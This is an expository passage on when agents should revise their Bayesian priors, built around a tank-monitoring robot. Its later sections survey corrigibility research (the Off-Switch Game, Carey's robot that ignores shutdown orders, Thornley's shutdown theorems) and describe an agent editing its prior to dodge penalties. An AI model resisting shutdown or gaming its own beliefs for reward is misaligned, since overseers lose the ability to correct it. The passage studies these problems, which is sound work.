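The tank robot can do what Demski describes. Suppose it finds that its stored prior for a leak is 0. Until now, a robot with that entry has simply used it. This robot treats the stored number as a reading, one that usually shows what its designers wrote but sometimes doesn't. It gives a probability of 0.0001 to the possibility that something has corrupted the entry, and it believes that in that case the designers' value was 0.01. If the entry is intact, the robot accepts the zero. Its effective prior for a leak is therefore

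0.9999 × 0 + 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

The robot is no longer certain that the tank is sound, and conditionalization can raise even a one-in-a-million probability. The robot can now treat the fault in its prior as a sensor fault, where the memory cell corresponds to the gauge and the corruption to the jam.

Suppose the gauge has passed a check on a tank the robot knows is sound, so it isn't stuck. The table shows what happens as "leak" readings come in from the original tank. The last column is for the next tank of the same make, which the same stored entry also covers.

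| "Leak" readings in a row | This tank leaks | The stored 0 is corrupt | Next tank leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.0035 |
| 7 | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.0083 |
| 8 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.0098 |

From five readings on, the two middle columns match to three decimal places, because a leak is possible only if the entry is corrupt. Readings from a tank are therefore also evidence about the robot's memory. The robot applies what it learns to other tanks, so after eight readings its prior for the next tank is close to the 0.01 that its designers intended. Checking the gauge could correct a robot's mistake about one tank, but it left the poor prior unchanged. Here the robot has corrected the prior too, though whether an agent would want such a correction is a separate question.

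The 0.0001 corruption rate in this calculation is itself a prior that the robot did not learn, and it is stored in the same memory. If the builders or a cosmic ray had set it to 0, the robot would have trusted its stored prior of 0 for a leak and been certain again. The robot could treat the corruption rate as a reading too. If it finds a stored rate of 0, gives that entry a 0.0001 probability of being corrupt, and believes the proper rate would then be 0.0001, its effective prior for a leak is 0.0001 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in ten billion.

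Each further level of this kind requires only a few more readings. A "leak" reading from a working gauge multiplies the odds of a leak by 9. A robot with one level of doubt needs seven such readings in a row to think a leak more likely than not, while a robot with two levels needs eleven and one with three needs fifteen. But each of these robots has a last entry that it uses without doubting it, and a zero there would disable all the levels below. These calculations also assume that faults affect entries independently. A single failure that wiped the whole memory would set every level to zero. It might also damage the part of the program that compares the levels, which is presumably why Demski adds that the robot must not be too damaged.

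### Oneself as a thermometer

People can't look up their prior probabilities, but they can ask how far to trust their own judgement. Roger White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether I should regard my opinions and yours as an outsider would, like the readings of two thermometers. If I should, it seems I can't reasonably trust my opinions over yours unless I already have a reason to think I'm more likely to be right. Hanson's astronomers face much the same problem. White uses probabilistic arguments to suggest that the problem may be less serious than it seems.

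Philosophers call evidence about the quality of someone's thinking, rather than about its subject, *higher-order evidence*. David Christensen has argued that such evidence can require a person to change their mind because it indicates that their earlier belief was less than rational. He holds that this applies even to an ideally rational agent, who might receive misleading evidence that they had made a mistake.

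Miriam Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* examines whether a Bayesian can agree. In her main example, adapted from Adam Elga, a cargo pilot has to work out mid-flight whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She starts with a credence of 0.5 that she does. The dials and gauges strongly support one answer or the other, and after some reasoning she becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control then tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, and that pilots in this state do no better than chance at such reasoning, although everything seems normal to them. In fact she is fine and has reasoned correctly. Many philosophers think her credence should still go back to about 0.5.

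This would be easy with an ordinary instrument, because a reading no better than chance has a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves the agent's belief unchanged. But before the flight, the pilot's prior already gave a high probability, say 0.95, to having enough fuel if the dials read as they now do. Hypoxia doesn't change how much fuel those dials indicate, so if she conditionalizes on the dials and the hypoxia together, she stays at 0.95 and ignores the warning.

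She might instead treat her verdict as an instrument reading. She would begin undecided, at 0.5, about whether the dials support "enough" or "not enough". Her verdict would raise that figure and the warning would bring it back down. Schoenfield shows that this leads to a contradiction. Those who want the pilot to heed the warning generally accept that her confidence in a claim should match her expectation of how confident her evidence makes it rational to be. If she thinks the dials are equally likely to support a confidence of 0.95 or 0.05 in "enough", her own confidence should be 0.5. But then 0.5 is the rational response to the dials alone, so they support neither answer. This contradicts the example's assumption that the dials strongly support one answer, which her verdict was supposed to indicate.

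Schoenfield suggests distinguishing what the pilot believes on the spot from what she would believe after reflection. Before reasoning, the pilot is unsure what she would conclude. Her conclusion would be a fact about her psychology, and she can treat it like any other reading. Schoenfield offers this as a description of what she herself does when she gives up a belief in such a case, not as a theory for ideal agents. The beliefs the pilot would reach on reflection still do not change by conditionalization.

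The tank robot's calculation avoids the contradiction for a similar reason. The robot was uncertain about ordinary past facts, namely what the designers wrote and whether a cosmic ray struck the cell, and never about which prior is rational. If it learned that the designers had written the zero deliberately and that nothing had changed it since, the calculation would give it no further reason to doubt the zero, even if the designers had poor judgment.

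Some philosophers see a regress here as well. If every judgement is a reading, interpreting it takes another judgement, which is also a reading. Schoenfield is not troubled by this because she thinks an agent can treat some complicated reasoning as a reading without treating every inference that way. Similarly, the robot can doubt its stored zero while still trusting its multiplication.

### Examining a prior by using it

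Yudkowsky doubts that there is any neutral position from which to judge a prior. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he imagines minds that learn backwards, like the researcher who grows less confident with every black raven she sees. They answer "Because it's never worked for us before!" when asked why they keep using priors that never work.

He still thinks priors can be questioned. He distinguishes an assumption that nobody may examine from one that a person examines with all their intelligence, even though that intelligence rests on the assumption. He examines his own brain this way, using that same brain because he has nothing else to use. He finds reason to doubt it, because it evolved for life on the savanna and not for mathematics, and reason to trust it, because natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that learned backwards. If a principle fails the examination,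 he says, it should be changed and everything examined again with the improved one.

One objection is that this permits arguing in a circle. Yudkowsky's example of a bad circle is a sheet of paper bearing the claims that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing in the process that put those words on the paper would make them match the mass of helium, whereas evolution partly explains how brains came to match the world. He admits in *My Kind of Reflection* that he has not worked out the exact difference between a bad circle and a legitimate loop. He also writes there that he came to these views by thinking about a self-modifying AI deciding whether to rewrite the part of itself that learns from experience. Such an AI should treat its own transistors like any others and use everything it has learned to decide.

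Demski observes that Yudkowsky's view conflicts with Hanson's. Yudkowsky thinks an agent needn't give up a prior just because it finds bias in the process that produced it, since no prior comes from an endless chain of unbiased steps. The tank robot follows Yudkowsky's advice about transistors by treating its memory cell as one more object that can break, and so it revises a prior because of the prior's history, as Hanson would want. It can do this because the beliefs it uses to examine the doubtful entry are separate from that entry. The minds that learn backwards lack this separation. They interpret their record of failure using the same prior that caused it, so every failure makes them more confident.

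### A standard the agent may be unable to apply

Bob Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, thinks that a prior may be good or bad because of facts outside the agent. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations, whether or not the believer can tell. Beddor extends this to priors. Suppose Ira starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese. His probabilities are coherent, and he cannot change his mind without violating conditionalization. Beddor can still call Ira's prior unjustified, because it is wildly inaccurate in the actual world and in others like it.

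One way to score a probability is 1 minus its squared distance from the truth, and its reliability is its average score over the similar situations. Suppose those situations are tanks of the weaker make, one in five of which leaks. A leak prior of 0.2 then averages 0.84, the highest score possible. The prior of 0.01 from the wrong manual averages 0.804, and a prior of zero averages 0.80. These last two scores are almost the same because they measure only the starting number, but "leak" readings could move only the 0.01, and that difference matters most to an agent that is going to learn.

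Beddor's ideal prior also includes certainties. He proves that, for any finite set of similar situations, the most reliable prior spreads its probability evenly over that set and gives zero to everything outside it. If no tank in the set leaks, the ideal robot is certain that its tank is sound. The robot's certainties therefore depend on which situations count as similar. Beddor leaves open whether these are the ones closest to the agent's own or the ones in which conditions are normal.

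His standard explains why the standing of a prior depends on more than its coherence and the agent's own opinion of it. But an agent can't apply the standard just by consulting its own conclusions. Beddor discusses a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked her fuel gauge. Each day she reads "full", infers that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right again. By Saturday she has concluded that the gauge is reliable. Conditionalization rules out this reasoning. Her only evidence is the readings, so her confidence that the gauge is reliable should equal the probability her prior assigned to that given those readings alone. A robot that is certain its tanks never leak would make the same mistake if it counted the tanks it believed it had seen stay sound as evidence for its prior.

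In another of Beddor's examples, Ira also learns backwards. He would learn more reliably by conditionalizing a different prior on the same evidence, but he judges that keeping his current prior is the most reliable way to learn.

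## Whether an agent would, and should, change its own prior

Ira, who learns backwards, keeps his prior because he uses it to judge every alternative. Agents with better priors do the same. Under the usual measures of accuracy, a coherent agent expects its own prior to be more accurate than any other, so an agent that wants only accuracy will keep its prior even when it is free to change it.

### Why a coherent agent refuses

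The argument needs a way to score beliefs, such as the squared error used above for the two coin-toss robots. Under this *Brier score*, a probability of x costs (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. Suppose an agent gives a claim probability p and considers replacing p with x. It has to weigh the two outcomes using p, since that is what it now believes, so it expects a penalty of

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

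This multiplies out to x² − 2px + p, which is the same as

(x − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on x. It is zero when x equals p and positive otherwise, so the agent expects the smallest penalty from the probability it already has. A score that works this way for every p is *strictly proper*.

For example, an agent with a prior of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if it keeps that prior. Moving the prior by 0.2 in either direction, to 0.5 or 0.9, adds 0.04 and raises the expected penalty to 0.25.

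The proof holds whether or not p is a good prior. The tank robot with the wrong manual expects a penalty of 0.0099 if it keeps its prior of 0.01 and 0.046 if it switches to the correct 0.2. A robot that starts at 0.2 expects 0.16 if it stays there and 0.196 if it switches to 0.01. Each robot expects switching to add 0.0361 to its penalty, so the one with the bad prior is just as opposed to switching as the one with the correct prior. A robot with a leak prior of zero expects no penalty if it keeps that prior, although it was the least reliable of the three by Beddor's standard.

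By the same reasoning, the robot would keep its way of interpreting evidence. After a "leak" reading, its present prior gives a 0.077 probability of a leak, while the better prior would give 0.67. Judged by the present prior, the expected penalty is 0.07 for answering 0.077 and 0.43 for answering 0.67.

If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth instead of its square, an agent at 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 from staying there and only 0.30 from moving to 1, so it would have a reason to become certain without any evidence. The main argument for strict propriety, as Ye explains it, is that a score without it would rule out some probabilities before anyone had looked at the evidence, because anyone who held them would always prefer different ones. Yet 0.7 may be exactly what the evidence supports, for instance when someone knows that a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads.

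Philosophers have given other reasons for keeping one's prior. Michael Titelbaum argues that long-term plans depend on stable priors, but Ye replies that this is a practical reason, and that sometimes no plans depend on the belief in question. Brian Hedden appeals to the view that any body of evidence supports only one set of probabilities, so an agent that already has the right probabilities could only change to wrong ones. That argument gives no reason to keep a prior that was wrong to begin with.

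### Accepting a worse prior to learn more

Ye accepts that accuracy is the main goal, that it should be measured with a strictly proper scoring rule, and that a rational agent maximises what it expects to achieve. But an agent may also care how accurate its beliefs will be later, and its present beliefs can affect what it learns.

Ye compares this to ordering lunch. A diner knows that the chicken salad is worth 1 to her. She has never tried the duck-egg soup, which is equally likely to be worth 5 or −5. For a single meal she should choose the salad, since the soup has an expected value of 0. If she will return next week, two salads are worth 2. Trying the soup today is worth 3 over the two visits:

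0.5 × (5 + 5) + 0.5 × (−5 + 1) = 3

She can order the soup again if she likes it and go back to the salad if she doesn't.

In the equivalent case for priors, an agent gives each of two possible worlds a probability of 1/2. God offers to tell it which world is actual if it first changes its prior to 1/3 for the first world and 2/3 for the second. Ye's score is the negative sum of the squared errors for both worlds, so a perfect score is 0. With the new prior, the agent would score −8/9 if the first world is actual and −2/9 if the second is. It still considers the worlds equally likely when it decides, so its expected score is −5/9.

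| | Expected score at first | Expected score later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1/2 and 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Change to 1/3 and 2/3 | −5/9 | 0 | −5/9 |

By changing its prior, the agent loses 1/18 at first and gains 1/2 later. It never stops thinking that its old prior is more accurate, but it accepts a worse one to get the information. The total score isn't strictly proper, but Ye says it doesn't have to be. The argument for strict propriety is about probabilities regardless of who holds them, while the total also counts the effects of a particular agent holding them.

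Ye also gives two more realistic ways in which changing a prior might lead to new information. Research on motivated reasoning suggests that people are better at finding flaws in reasoning that goes against their beliefs, so someone who gave up a prior might see more clearly what was wrong with it. A scientist who became confident in a theory might also run experiments that she would not have bothered with while she was neutral. Pretending to be confident might not motivate her enough.

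Both reasons apply to people more than to ideal reasoners, and Ye accepts that the argument might work only for non-ideal agents. Such agents may not be able to change their priors at will, though they may be able to gradually. Ye also lists cases where a change would not be worthwhile: the agent won't live long enough to benefit, it already has most of the relevant evidence, or the evidence will arrive regardless of what it believes. The last case usually applies to the tank robot, because its gauge gives the same readings whatever the robot believes.

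But suppose an engineer will inspect the tank and report the truth only if the robot's stored prior for a leak is at least 0.2. Raising the prior from 0.01 to 0.2 adds 0.036 to the robot's expected penalty until the engineer arrives. After that, knowing the answer lowers its expected penalty by 0.0099 each time its belief is scored, so the change is worthwhile if the robot expects to be scored at least four times after the report. A robot with a prior of zero, however, expects no reduction, because it thinks its belief about the leak is already perfect. On Ye's argument, then, an agent has no reason to give up a false certainty to become more accurate about the matter it is certain of.

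The argument also doesn't always favour a better prior. The agent in the example with God would have moved to 2/3 and 1/3 just as readily if God had asked for that. Ye's first realistic reason for changing a prior is closer to correcting it, because someone who looks at an old prior from outside may find a real flaw in it.

An evidentialist, who thinks beliefs should always fit the evidence one has now, will object that this gives up a good belief for some future benefit. Ye answers that the argument is for people who already judge beliefs by their expected accuracy. Ye also thinks evidentialists can accept a weaker norm, under which an inquirer breaks their rule less and less often. As an inquiry goes on, there is less left to discover, so a change of prior is less likely to gain more accuracy than it loses. This may not satisfy someone who thinks every violation is irrational, however rare.

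### Limits, tampering and rewards

The proof also treats every set of probabilities as equally easy to use, but real agents have limited time and memory. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, cites a proof that conditionalization is NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for every large problem. Even approximating it is NP-hard.

Suppose the robot's full model runs so slowly that the robot would have to act before it could use the evening's "leak" reading. It could switch to the simpler model that leaves out stuck gauges, which gives a leak a probability of 0.083 after the reading instead of the correct 0.077. Judged by the full model, this error adds only 0.00004 to the expected penalty, whereas leaving the probability at 0.01 would add 0.0045. The robot should therefore prefer the simpler prior for this decision. If it then forgets to switch back, five "leak" readings will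 raise its probability of a leak to 0.998 instead of 0.375. Limited memory forces similar compromises, since a robot with room for only one leak rate has to use it for every make of tank.

Neth also points out that an agent may have good reason to doubt that it will always conditionalize, because it is a physical system that can go wrong in many ways. An agent with any such doubt can sometimes rationally turn down free information. Ye's agent can be sure of gaining from what God tells it only if it is sure that it will use the information properly.

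Known tampering is another exception. Say the robot learns that a vandal will set its prior for a leak to zero tonight. It now expects a slightly smaller penalty from a prior of 0.01 than from zero, so it has a reason to leave itself an instruction to restore 0.01 in the morning. It has to do this in advance, because once the prior is zero it will consider the repair a mistake. If the vandal has already changed the prior, the robot needs a separate record of the damage, like the corruption rate it used to repair its memory.

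Finally, an agent might receive a reward for what it believes. If the builders reward the robot for having a prior of 0.2, it may have a good reason to adopt that number, but the reason has nothing to do with leaks, since they could have rewarded a prior of zero instead.

### The case against permission

Rewards of that kind are one reason not to let an agent edit its own prior, since it may choose beliefs that improve its reward, and those beliefs may be very hard to undo. A robot that cares about the tank gains nothing by deciding that the tank is sound, because the decision doesn't mend any leaks. But if the robot loses points in proportion to the probability it gives to a leak, it can avoid the loss by setting its prior for a leak to zero. It will then be certain that the tank is sound, and its prior will give it no reason to reverse the change.

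Another reason is that a bookmaker who knows how an agent plans to change its beliefs can sometimes offer it a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. This is called a *diachronic* (or dynamic) *Dutch book*, and the argument is also used to defend Jeffrey's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the version for conditionalization to David Lewis, although Paul Teller published it first, in 1973.

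Suppose the robot starts with its leak prior of 0.01 and plans to switch to the better prior of 0.2 if the gauge reads "leak". Conditionalization would take it to 0.0771 after that reading, but its plan will take it to 0.6739. The bookmaker knows the plan and offers it these bets, each of which it considers fair at the time:

1. Before the reading, the robot sells the bookmaker a ticket that pays $100 if the tank leaks. The price is $7.71, and the sale is off unless the gauge reads "leak".
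2. Also before the reading, the robot buys a ticket that pays $59.68 if the gauge reads "leak". It gives that reading a probability of 0.117, so it pays $6.98.
3. If the gauge reads "leak", the robot buys back the first ticket for $67.39.

If the gauge reads "no leak", the robot has lost the $6.98. If it reads "leak", the robot collects $59.68 from the second ticket but loses the same amount by selling the first cheaply and buying it back at a high price, so it is still down $6.98 whether or not the tank leaks. The size of the loss is unimportant. In a similar example in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, Talbott (2008) has an agent lose two cents however things turn out.

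The robot loses money even though 0.2 is the right prior. Its mistake is to trade on 0.01 while planning to trade on 0.2 later. If it had switched before betting and set all its prices by the new prior, the bookmaker would have had no difference to exploit. The bookmaker also needs to know about the switch in advance. As Bas van Fraassen pointed out, a bookmaker can't guarantee a profit from an agent that breaks the rule without having committed itself to breaking it in a particular way. A robot that finds the right manual by surprise and switches on the spot is therefore safe from these bets, but one with a rule for switching in its program is vulnerable, because anyone who can read the program knows what the robot will do.

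The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the bets to reveal a tension in the agent's beliefs, even if the robot refuses to bet or never loses money. Before the reading, the robot's probabilities imply that it should respond to a "leak" reading with a probability of 0.077, but it plans to respond with 0.67. Brian Skyrms proved that an agent that plans to conditionalize avoids the problem.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

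A similar set of bets seems to prove too much. The *reflection principle*, due to van Fraassen, requires an agent to trust its future beliefs. If P₀ is its probability now and P₁ its probability later, then for any claim A,

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

An agent that violates the principle is also open to a diachronic Dutch book, but sometimes an agent clearly should violate it. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, discusses David Christensen's example of a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take the drug should not become 99% confident now. In William Talbott's example, a person eating spaghetti knows that she will eventually forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. She shouldn't lower her confidence that she is having spaghetti tonight to 10% while she is eating it.

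Briggs separates bets that reveal *incoherence* from bets that reveal only *self-doubt*. Believing a claim and its denial is incoherent, because they can't both be true. Suspecting that you believe both is self-doubt but not incoherence, because there are possible worlds in which you do. Briggs considers how the same bets would turn out in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different beliefs and would not have accepted the bets. Bets that lose in every world reveal incoherence, while bets that are sure to lose only in worlds where the agent's beliefs would make it accept them reveal self-doubt. Given that the agent can't mistake its evidence, the bets against an agent that violates conditionalization reveal incoherence, and the bets against one that violates reflection reveal only self-doubt.

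An agent may reasonably doubt its own future beliefs. Briggs shows that an agent must obey reflection about a claim if it is certain that it will update on that claim by conditionalization and that its evidence will be true. An agent without that certainty should discount its future belief by the amount it expects to go wrong. For example, suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will believe whatever he says. If you learn now that he will convince you that the coin landed heads, you should be 95% confident of heads, because there is a 10% chance that he is guessing and half his guesses are wrong.

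One of Briggs's examples involves a change of standards, which is closer to a change of prior. Suppose you are agnostic and are thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. You are 90% confident that if you go, you will come to believe in God. If you think the university would ruin your judgement, you should ignore that future belief when deciding what to believe now, but you should take it seriously if you think you would learn to notice evidence that you now miss. Briggs's account allows for both cases, but not for an education that gives you good reason to doubt conditionalization itself.

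A robot that expects a vandal to change its prior is like the person about to take the drug. It can reasonably distrust its future beliefs, and the bets against it don't show that anything is wrong with it now. The distinction is a weaker defense of a robot that plans the change itself, since Briggs would count that as incoherence. But Briggs allows that incoherence is sometimes worth choosing, for instance if the drug's benefits outweigh its effect on your beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear what Briggs means by incoherence, and doubtful that a planned violation is inconsistent in quite the same way as probabilities that break the basic rules. The objection to the robot's plan is therefore weaker than the word "incoherent" suggests.

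Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, gives a test that does not involve bets. Sometimes an agent's beliefs shift and it can't say what it has learned. Huttegger proves that such shifts can be represented as conditionalization on some proposition, perhaps one the agent has no words for, only if the prior is a weighted average of the beliefs the agent might move to. The robot could pass by moving from 0.01 to 0.2 with probability 0.05 and to zero with probability 0.95, because the weighted average is 0.01. It would fail if it were certain to move to 0.2.

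Raising a probability from zero to any positive value always fails the test. Huttegger takes failing to mean, at least to a first approximation, that no learning supports the shift and that it is epistemically irrational. By this standard, a robot that overwrites a zero is irrational even if the zero was a typing error. The robot could not have corrected the zero by learning, but that seems a poor reason to leave the error in place.

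### The case for permission

If nothing can change an agent's prior, the agent keeps its designers' mistakes. But letting a robot edit its own prior may not help much, because a robot that cares about accuracy sees no reason to do so. The robot at 0.01 expects to lose accuracy by moving to 0.2, so somebody else will probably have to make the correction. If the robot thinks they chose the new number without evidence, it will object to their edit for the same reason. It should welcome the edit only if it believes that they know something relevant, for example if it believes they would type 0.2 only after finding out which make of tank they had bought.

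An AI system is *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), if a system that isn't corrigible starts with the wrong goals, or the wrong instructions for working out its goals, and can stop people from changing them, people may not be able to fix the mistake once they notice it.

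One proposal is to make the system uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to listen to them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in 2017 as the Off-Switch Game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. Neth explains the game with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely, so booking is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, she will say yes with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Alice knows what she wants and answers accordingly, Rob never does worse by letting her decide.

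### A robot that ignores the off switch

That result assumes that Rob's beliefs about Alice are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when they are not. In one of its games, the robot can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the robot believes that the risky plan is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

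The faulty robot prefers the risky plan whatever θ is, so the human's orders can teach it about θ but can't change its choice. A shutdown command doesn't help either, because the robot values shutting down at 0 and expects at least 2 from carrying on. In 5% of games the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and since the human can never gain more than 2, they lose on average whatever orders they give.

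Carey says that a mistaken prior would cause the same problem with a trivial change to the example. Suppose the robot has the right formula but gives θ = 1 a prior probability of one in a million, and thinks that humans give the wrong order one time in 200. An order to shut down then raises the probability that θ is 1 to about 0.0002. The robot ignores the order because it expects 2 − 52 × 0.0002, or about 1.99, from carrying on. A third order would convince it, if it had time to receive that many and thought that each mistake would be independent. With a prior of zero, it would conclude that the human kept making mistakes, just as the tank robot concluded that the engineer had taken a bribe.

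The earlier theorems don't rule this out because they assume that the robot has the correct posterior over what the human wants. One suggested safeguard is for the robot to follow orders for a while and check whether its model predicts them. But this check relies on the model it is supposed to test. If the model treated two different actions as the same one, its predictions would look perfect, and the robot would go on to choose the worse action every time.

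Neth reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a programming error. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel's value to Alice is between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But Alice might misspeak, lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If Rob thinks there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, he does better to book without asking. This is sensible if his prior is reasonable but could be disastrous if it is strange. Rob is uncertain by design because nobody knows how to write down exactly what people want, and writing down the right prior over what they want is presumably just as hard.

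*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if a human is not perfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee it. How the result depends on the robot's prior is an open question. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), where the robot and the human may each see only part of the situation, a rational robot always defers to a human who knows more than it does and never to one who knows less. A robot that is certain of something false could easily misjudge which of them knows more.

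Carey instead proposes making shutdown independent of the robot's beliefs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the human can order the safe plan and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one, which raises the average result to 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the places where the command works if it can, because it still expects to do better if nobody stops it. The theorems in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest that this difficulty is general, because agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

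Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that the robot has no incentive to remove or avoid even if its prior is badly wrong. This would let the operators stop a robot that they could not persuade. But they would be judging the robot by their own prior, which could also be wrong, as when the builders of the tank robot picked up the wrong manual.

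## Procedures for revising a prior

The operators who picked up the wrong manual could find the right manual and type in 0.2. An agent that has to revise its own prior needs a procedure, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several. Each procedure needs a trigger and a method for choosing new probabilities.

The robot with a leak prior of zero is a hard test for all of these procedures. After five "leak" readings, it is 99.9% sure that its gauge is stuck, and more "leak" readings only make it surer.

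### Keeping some probability in reserve

An agent can leave room for theories that nobody has thought of yet by adding a *catch-all* to its list of hypotheses, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. When somebody formulates a new theory, the agent adds it to the list and gives it part of the catch-all's probability. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this idea in 1970, and John Earman later described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all.

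In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) propose rules, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, for revising a prior to include a new hypothesis. Their example is a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for Salmonella. She assumes that her test strips never err, that 1% of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes precautions, and that 20% are infected in one that doesn't. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. The probability of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so if she started with even odds, she should now be practically certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives are improbable even for a careless kitchen, so she considers a third hypothesis, that the strips are contaminated and would test positive on anything.

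Conditionalization gives her no way to add this hypothesis. Under Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule, she gives it a prior retroactively. She scales down the two original priors by a common factor, which preserves their ratio, and then conditions all three hypotheses on the five results. If the three priors are equal, the results make contaminated strips 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, even though she thought of contamination only after seeing the results.

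She also has to restate those results. She had counted five infected dishes as her evidence, but now she can count only five positive tests. She could not have made this correction if she had kept only her interpretation of the tests.

The same rule corrects the beliefs of the robot whose builders forgot that gauges can stick. After five "leak" readings, the robot gives a leak a probability of 0.998. If it then considers a stuck gauge and gives that hypothesis a retroactive prior of 0.01, its probability of a leak falls to 0.375, the same value it would have reached if the builders had included the hypothesis from the start.

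A catch-all is hard to update because it makes no definite predictions. Suppose the robot with the zero prior for a leak also has a catch-all with a prior of 0.1. To update on five "leak" readings, it needs to know how probable they are if none of its theories is true. The probability of the catch-all should rise to 0.92 if the true theory makes the readings certain, and fall to 0 if it rules them out. The robot has no way to choose a figure between these, and since its probabilities must sum to 1, it can't work out the others either.

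Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this and, following Shimony, give the catch-all no definite number. The agent normally assumes that the truth is among the theories it has formulated, and it brings the catch-all back into its calculations when a new theory appears. The ratios between the formulated theories' probabilities don't depend on the unknown figures, so the agent can still compare those theories. The robot could work out how much more probable a leak is than a stuck gauge, but not the probability of a leak itself.

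A definite number would solve that problem, but each new theory would then use up some of the reserve, which worried Earman. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and every new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth theory gets a prior of only about 0.0001, however good it is. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never specifying how large the reserve is.

Their rules also don't tell the agent when to look for a new theory, and an agent that keeps finding new ones may never settle on the truth. The merging of opinions that Blackwell and Dubins studied requires some limit on how the agent adopts new hypotheses. Without one, the agent might forever adopt false hypotheses devised to fit all the past data perfectly. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's proposal loses the usual guarantee of merging with the true hypothesis, and offers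 a version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

A catch-all can help the robot with the zero prior only if the robot's builders never mentioned leaks. In that case, the catch-all covers leaks, so the robot can formulate the hypothesis, give it a retroactive prior of 0.01 and reach 0.375. If "leak" is already on the robot's list with a prior of zero, the catch-all doesn't cover it, and the rule keeps it at zero.

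Even a robot that can add the hypothesis of a leak may not come to believe it. Wenmackers and Romeijn identify a hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to the evidence. If the only evidence is one gauge's readings, a leaking tank with a working gauge is the same hypothesis as an intact tank with a gauge that reads backwards. The robot needs other evidence, such as a puddle, before it can treat them as different.

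### Switching priors after a surprise

People who get a shock sometimes change their beliefs by more than Bayes' rule allows. The economist Pietro Ortoleva gives the example of an investor who relies on an economic model that assigned a tiny probability to a financial crisis. When the crisis comes, she may decide she had the wrong model all along.

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes such an agent with two additions to the usual Bayesian model. One is a threshold, and the other is a *prior over priors*, which gives a weight to each prior the agent might use. It starts with the prior that has the greatest weight. When evidence E arrives, it looks at the probability that this prior gave to E. If the figure is above the threshold, the agent conditionalizes as usual. Otherwise it goes back to its prior over priors and picks the prior for which

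(weight of the prior) × (probability the prior gave to E)

is largest. It then conditions the new prior on E.

Suppose the tank robot has two priors available and a threshold of 0.05, and gets a report containing five "leak" readings.

| Prior for a leak | Weight | Probability of five "leak" readings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.0090 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.0127 |

The robot has been using the first prior, under which the readings had a probability below the threshold. It therefore switches to the second prior, which has the larger product, and its probability of a leak rises from 0 to 0.94.

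An ordinary Bayesian robot with the same weights would have averaged the two priors, started with a leak prior of 0.02, and reached 0.55 after the five readings without switching priors. Ortoleva's robot was stuck at zero only because it ignored every prior except the one with the most weight. Ortoleva accepts that this seems irrational but suggests reasons someone might do it. For example, working out the consequences of many models takes a lot of work, and an agent that considers too many complex theories may fit its past data too closely and predict badly.

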